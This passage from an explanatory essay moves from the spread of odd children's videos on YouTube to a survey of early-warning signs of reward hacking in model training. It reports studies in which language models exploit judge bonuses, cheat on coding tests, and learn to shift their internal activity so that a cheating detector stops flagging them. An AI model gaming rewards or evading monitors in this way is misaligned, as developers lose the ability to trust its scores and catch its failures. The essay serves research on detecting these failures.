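Selection by recommendation explains the popular formats better than it explains the strangest videos. Surprise eggs and Finger Family songs drew huge audiences, and producers made more of them. But among the Elsagate-related videos that Papadamou and colleagues labelled, the suitable ones had substantially more views than the disturbing ones. About 97% of the recommendations from inappropriate videos led to appropriate ones, although an inappropriate video was about five times as likely as an appropriate one to lead to another inappropriate video. The simulated toddler also encountered most of the inappropriate videos near the start of a session, not after a long chain of recommendations.

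Some of the rest are meant to shock. Bridle recognised many of the violent Peppa Pig videos as parodies in a style common on the internet. The makers of the TikTok fruit videos also acted deliberately. One video features a "Carrot Khalifah" who promises that the Carrot State will rise again, and its uploader used hashtags that supporters of Islamic State use. The uploader did not choose these references by chance, but may have chosen them because shocking videos attract viewers.

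There is clearer evidence that channels copy each other. Bridle found versions of Toy Freaks from Asia and Russia, and Engelbrecht found Jo Jo Funland copying CoComelon and Baby Shark. Copying can also spread features that nobody chose for their effect. A crying character appears in every BABYFUN TV head-swapping video that Bridle watched, and in a separate format called "Bad Baby". The crying may hold children's attention, or producers may have copied it only because it came with the game. The eggs from which AI-generated wolves and horses hatch could be left over from the surprise-egg craze, but no one has traced their origin.

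Finally, toddlers may like things that adults find senseless. "Wrong Heads" is more coherent than its title suggests, because a child can follow the rule that a mismatch leads to crying and a match to cheering. Traditional nursery rhymes are also full of impossible events, such as a cow jumping over the moon. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher who makes AI videos for children in Pakistan, told the Times that television and other channels for children also rely heavily on visual effects.

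This defence works for a talking animal or a matching game, but not for "Conmecticut" or for consonants in a lesson about vowels. Children did not ask for those mistakes, which neither raised nor lowered the view count. They probably remained because the software made them and nobody removed them. The objects that change shape are harder to explain, since they may have begun as mistakes and then turned out to hold attention. A toddler who keeps watching may be amused or puzzled, or may not know how to stop the next video from starting. YouTube could compare how long children watch otherwise identical videos with and without the shape changes, but it has published no such test.

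## Warning signs that appear before outputs break down

YouTube surveys viewers about videos already on the site. Someone training a model would rather know about a breakdown earlier, while they can still stop and keep a good version. Researchers have proposed several measurements for this, but most detect a breakdown as it happens, and only a few have predicted one.

### The gap between the metric and an independent measure

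The most direct sign is a score that keeps rising while a separate measure of quality does not. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a language model as judge, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had one chosen feature, such as self-praise. The separate measure was the judge's score without the bonus. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the gap between the two scores had become large and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Exploitation began in six of the eight runs, at steps ranging from 68 to 478.

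Wang and colleagues also found an earlier sign in the same runs, an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. An odds ratio compares how common a feature is in good and bad answers. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Start of exploitation (step) |
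|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, a higher ratio meant an earlier start, as the Price equation would suggest. But the ratio doesn't predict exactly when the start will come, and developers usually can't calculate it because they don't know which feature the judge favours.

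Without a known bonus to subtract, a developer needs a second judge. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes how Anthropic split its human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, tuned a language model against one reward model and scored it with both. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that this method can understate overoptimization because both reward models started from the same pretraining. In their own experiments, they measured less overoptimization when the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models than when it was a general language model that had never seen those comparisons.

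An independent judge also has to measure the quality that is falling. According to Lambert, before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, its offline tests looked good and trial users preferred the new model. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test that tracked flattery.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a detector could work without the independent score. They gave an AI agent the training log, which contained the prompts, answers and visible scores, and had it compare early answers with late ones. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them in the run that rewarded a set format. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six runs. Because the agent needs late answers for comparison, it dates a breakdown after it has happened. All six runs contained exploitation,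 so these results don't give a false-alarm rate.

### Distance from the starting point

KL divergence is easy to track during training, but no single value marks where quality starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' curves, the KL divergence at which quality peaked depended on the reward model.

The reading can also fall again after a collapse. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee trained a small model with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was −1 for each character above or below that target. Before it had seen 1% of the data, the model began filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. At one character per token, that output scores −236, which is poor but much better than the score of about −1,000 for 256 tokens of English.

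After the collapse, all eight attempts at each post got the same score, so their advantages were zero and the reward no longer affected training. The KL divergence had jumped during the collapse, but with only the KL penalty left to optimize, it soon dropped to about 0.05 while the reward stayed flat. Anyone who checked the KL divergence only then would have thought the model was still close to its starting point.

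Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, showed that the damage can also come suddenly. They trained agents with nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. With five of the rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true goal, and with four of those five the decline included a sudden shift in behaviour.

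In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars and its reward was the average speed of all the cars, although the true goal was short journeys. Agents with small neural networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. In a hypothetical example with 20 cars, merging slows every car to 55 miles an hour. If one car stays on the ramp and the other 19 travel at 60, its passengers never arrive, but the average rises from 55 to 57.

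The small agents' results showed no sign of the shift. It appeared between agents of different sizes, not during one agent's training, so the main lesson is that a reward that was safe for a weaker model may not be safe for a stronger one.

Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare an agent's choices with those of a trusted agent in the same situations. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad agent a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gets 50%. Three detectors on five tasks scored between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. The pandemic task had only six bad agents and seven acceptable ones. Of the 42 possible pairs, one detector ranked 19 correctly and another ranked 37 correctly. Difference from the trusted agent is also a crude warning sign, because an agent may differ by being better.

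### Outliers inside a reward model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model to compress each answer into an internal representation that keeps only what predicts human preferences. In that representation, answers that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimized mostly lay far from anything the language model had written before tuning.

Their Cluster Separation Index groups the tuned model's answers into clusters and measures the distance *d* from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from before tuning:

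CSI = Σ (answers in the cluster) × *d*

A cluster of 50 answers at a distance of 2 adds 100 to the index. In a run tuned against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The outliers appeared at the same time, so the index detected the problem without forecasting it, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge some delay. The index also grows with the number of answers in the sample, so a threshold from one experiment can't simply carry over to another.

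A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), uses the share of answers that are statistical outliers as a warning sign. It divides the shift in each direction by the original answers' standard deviation in that direction, so a shift of 2 counts as 4 where the standard deviation is 0.5, but as 0.5 where it is 4. An answer is an outlier if fewer than 1% of the original answers would be that far out, so a model that hadn't changed would still have about 1% outliers.

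Across four language models, this share stayed low early in tuning and then rose sharply, again as the outliers appeared. The method depends on the special reward model, because Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary one were more scattered and did not reliably indicate overoptimization. The study also used GPT-4 to identify overoptimized answers, so the results partly show agreement between two automatic judges.

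### Entropy, repetition and length

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a 99% chance of one and a 1% chance of the other give 0.06. Falling entropy can mean that a model is converging on one trick or that it is learning to solve a problem reliably. Some nonsense also has high entropy. Ten equally likely digits give 2.3, so an alarm for falling entropy might not have gone off while Mukherjee's model filled its summaries with random numbers. The spread of the rewards was a better warning sign in that case because it fell to zero, although it would also have been zero for eight perfect summaries.

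Simple counts of text features can be more revealing. Eisenstein and colleagues used the human comparisons as a baseline and looked for features that tuning had pushed far outside it. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers in the comparisons, but in roughly 50% of answers after tuning. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest run of text they shared with the post. When tuning rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. An alarm for length therefore has to detect both increases and decreases.

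These counts changed during training, so a developer who plotted them could have stopped partway. But Eisenstein and colleagues chose the features by hand after seeing what the tuned models wrote. A developer has to guess in advance what to count, and few would have thought to include mentions of goblins.

### Disagreement among reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should get a lower score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tested two cautious ways of combining their scores:

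worst case: *R* = lowest of the five scores

variance penalty: *R* = mean − λ × variance

Suppose five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2, but both cautious rules choose the second. The first answer's lowest score is only 1, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty for its variance of 4 reduces its score from 2 to 0.

Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization with up to 12,500 answers to choose from, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the rules still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got about the same results from one reward model with three output layers as from three separate models, using less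 compute. Both papers used the ensemble to change the reward, so they don't show how well disagreement would work as a warning sign.

Eisenstein and colleagues tracked disagreement between reward models during tuning. For each task and model size, they made 25 reward models from five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times separately. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary examples, but their rankings of the language model's answers diverged as tuning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Rankings differed more between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those from the same run, and models from different runs also made better ensembles.

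But the ensembles did not prevent the lists or the long summaries, because all their members rated those features highly. A simple calculation shows why adding members doesn't help. If every reward model has the same error *b*, plus an independent error with variance σ², the average of *k* models has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*k*

With *b* and σ both equal to 1, this is 2 for one model, 1.2 for five and 1.001 for a thousand. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for tuning. As the ensemble grows, tuning leads to the language model that best suits the average reward, including any error the ensemble's members share.

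Coste and colleagues were more optimistic than Eisenstein and colleagues, perhaps because the labels in Coste's study came from a larger reward model. Human comparisons may contain more of the biases that every reward model learns.

### Detectors from 2026

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a detector for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, before the model had learned to cheat. They used another language model to write sample solutions to coding problems, including some that used an exploit, some that discussed it but rejected it, and some that didn't mention it. They ran these solutions through GPT-OSS-20B and trained the detector on the model's internal activity. They then applied the detector, unchanged, to a version of the model that had learned to cheat on the tests through reinforcement learning.

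The detector caught every cheating response among 553 and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of those 14 responses contained passages about cheating. In one, the model had settled on an exploit, but the response ended before it wrote any code. For individual tokens, the AUROC was 99.5%. A related version, trained without labels for cheating, showed that internal activity began to shift, on average, shortly before the first passage marked as cheating. However, the sample solutions covered the same three types of exploit that the model later used, so these figures are weak evidence of how well detection would work on exploits that nobody has foreseen.

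*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to forecast cheating before training begins. Its simulator stores the chances that a model will solve each coding problem, cheat on it or do something else, and learns from past runs how each round of training changes those chances. The researchers fitted it to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when at least half of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers would be cheats. Across eight new training plans, the median prediction was off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same plan were off by 23.5%, because runs vary and five is a small sample.

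A model that cheated more at the start did not always take less time to reach the halfway mark, where half its answers were cheats, so the starting rate is an unreliable sign by itself. The simulator also helped the researchers find an order of problems that let training run 96.6% longer before cheating took over. However, the simulator covers only two known loopholes, and the problem is already severe by the halfway mark.

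### Ruling out an engineering fault

A collapse may have a cause unrelated to the metric. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program often generates the text and another calculates the updates. The two can give the same token slightly different probabilities because of rounding and differences in the order of arithmetic. The second program then calculates the updates as if a slightly different model had written the text. In 2025, researchers reported that this mismatch can make training runs collapse.

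The quantity to check is the ratio

*w* = (probability from the training program) / (probability from the sampling program)

which should be 1 when both programs use the same weights. Suppose each token's ratio is 0.99. Over 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole text is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the 1% errors go in random directions, they mostly cancel and the total is typically off by a factor of less than 1.5. Small errors therefore matter most when they are systematic and the outputs are long, as they are in reasoning models.

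An engineer can run the same text through both programs shortly before the collapse and compare the probabilities. If they differ, the engineer can restart from an earlier version and use one program for both calculations, without changing the reward. If the collapse no longer happens, the metric alone was not enough to cause it. The reward curve is another clue. Exploitation raises the score, so a score that falls along with the quality suggests a fault. Faults can also arise after training, as the rerun of R1 on a different host suggested.

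### Signs in published content

None of these experiments used published articles or videos, so they did not test the equivalent signs for publishers. Near-duplicate titles are easy to measure, for example by dividing the number of words two titles share by the number of distinct words across both. eHow's two articles on slacking at work score 9/10. But the Finger Family songs by Bounce Patrol Kids would also have similar titles, and those videos made sense.

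Upload rate has the same weakness. Jo Jo Funland's 50 videos a day would set off an alarm, but so would a busy news agency's uploads. Channels too small to attract attention, such as BABYFUN TV, can also produce strange videos. A high upload rate is better evidence that nobody checks the videos than that the videos are incoherent.

A gap between engagement and viewers' survey answers is a more promising sign because the surveys are independent of the metric. Pan and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Stray on how YouTube's emphasis on watch time harmed user satisfaction. That work shows that a gap can develop, but not that it develops early enough to serve as a warning. To test all three signs, researchers could record them for a random sample of channels, then have people who haven't seen those figures rate the channels' new videos a year later.

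### When a sign becomes part of the metric

Once a warning sign proves useful, developers have a reason to build it into the reward. Pan and colleagues warned that training would then optimise against the detector too. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this in two ways. In the first, training directly minimised the detector's score. It could do this by changing the internal activity that the detector reads, even if the model's behaviour did not improve. By step 720, the original detector no longer flagged known examples of cheating when the researchers ran them through the trained model.

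In the second case, the detector only reduced the reward for outputs it flagged, so training could not act directly on the internal activity. The detector still caught nearly all the known examples, and cheating stayed close to zero in three runs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu don't know whether this would last through much longer training.

Other signs lose some of their value in the same way. Miao and colleagues penalised distance from the original answers during tuning, so a low share of outliers afterwards is weak evidence that the answers were good. They needed separate comparisons by GPT-4 to show that the answers were good. Similarly, a model rewarded for language consistency, as R1 was, can keep to one language while its reasoning becomes hard to follow in other ways.

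If developers keep a measurement out of the reward but use it to choose which finished model to release, they are still partly selecting for the measurement's errors.
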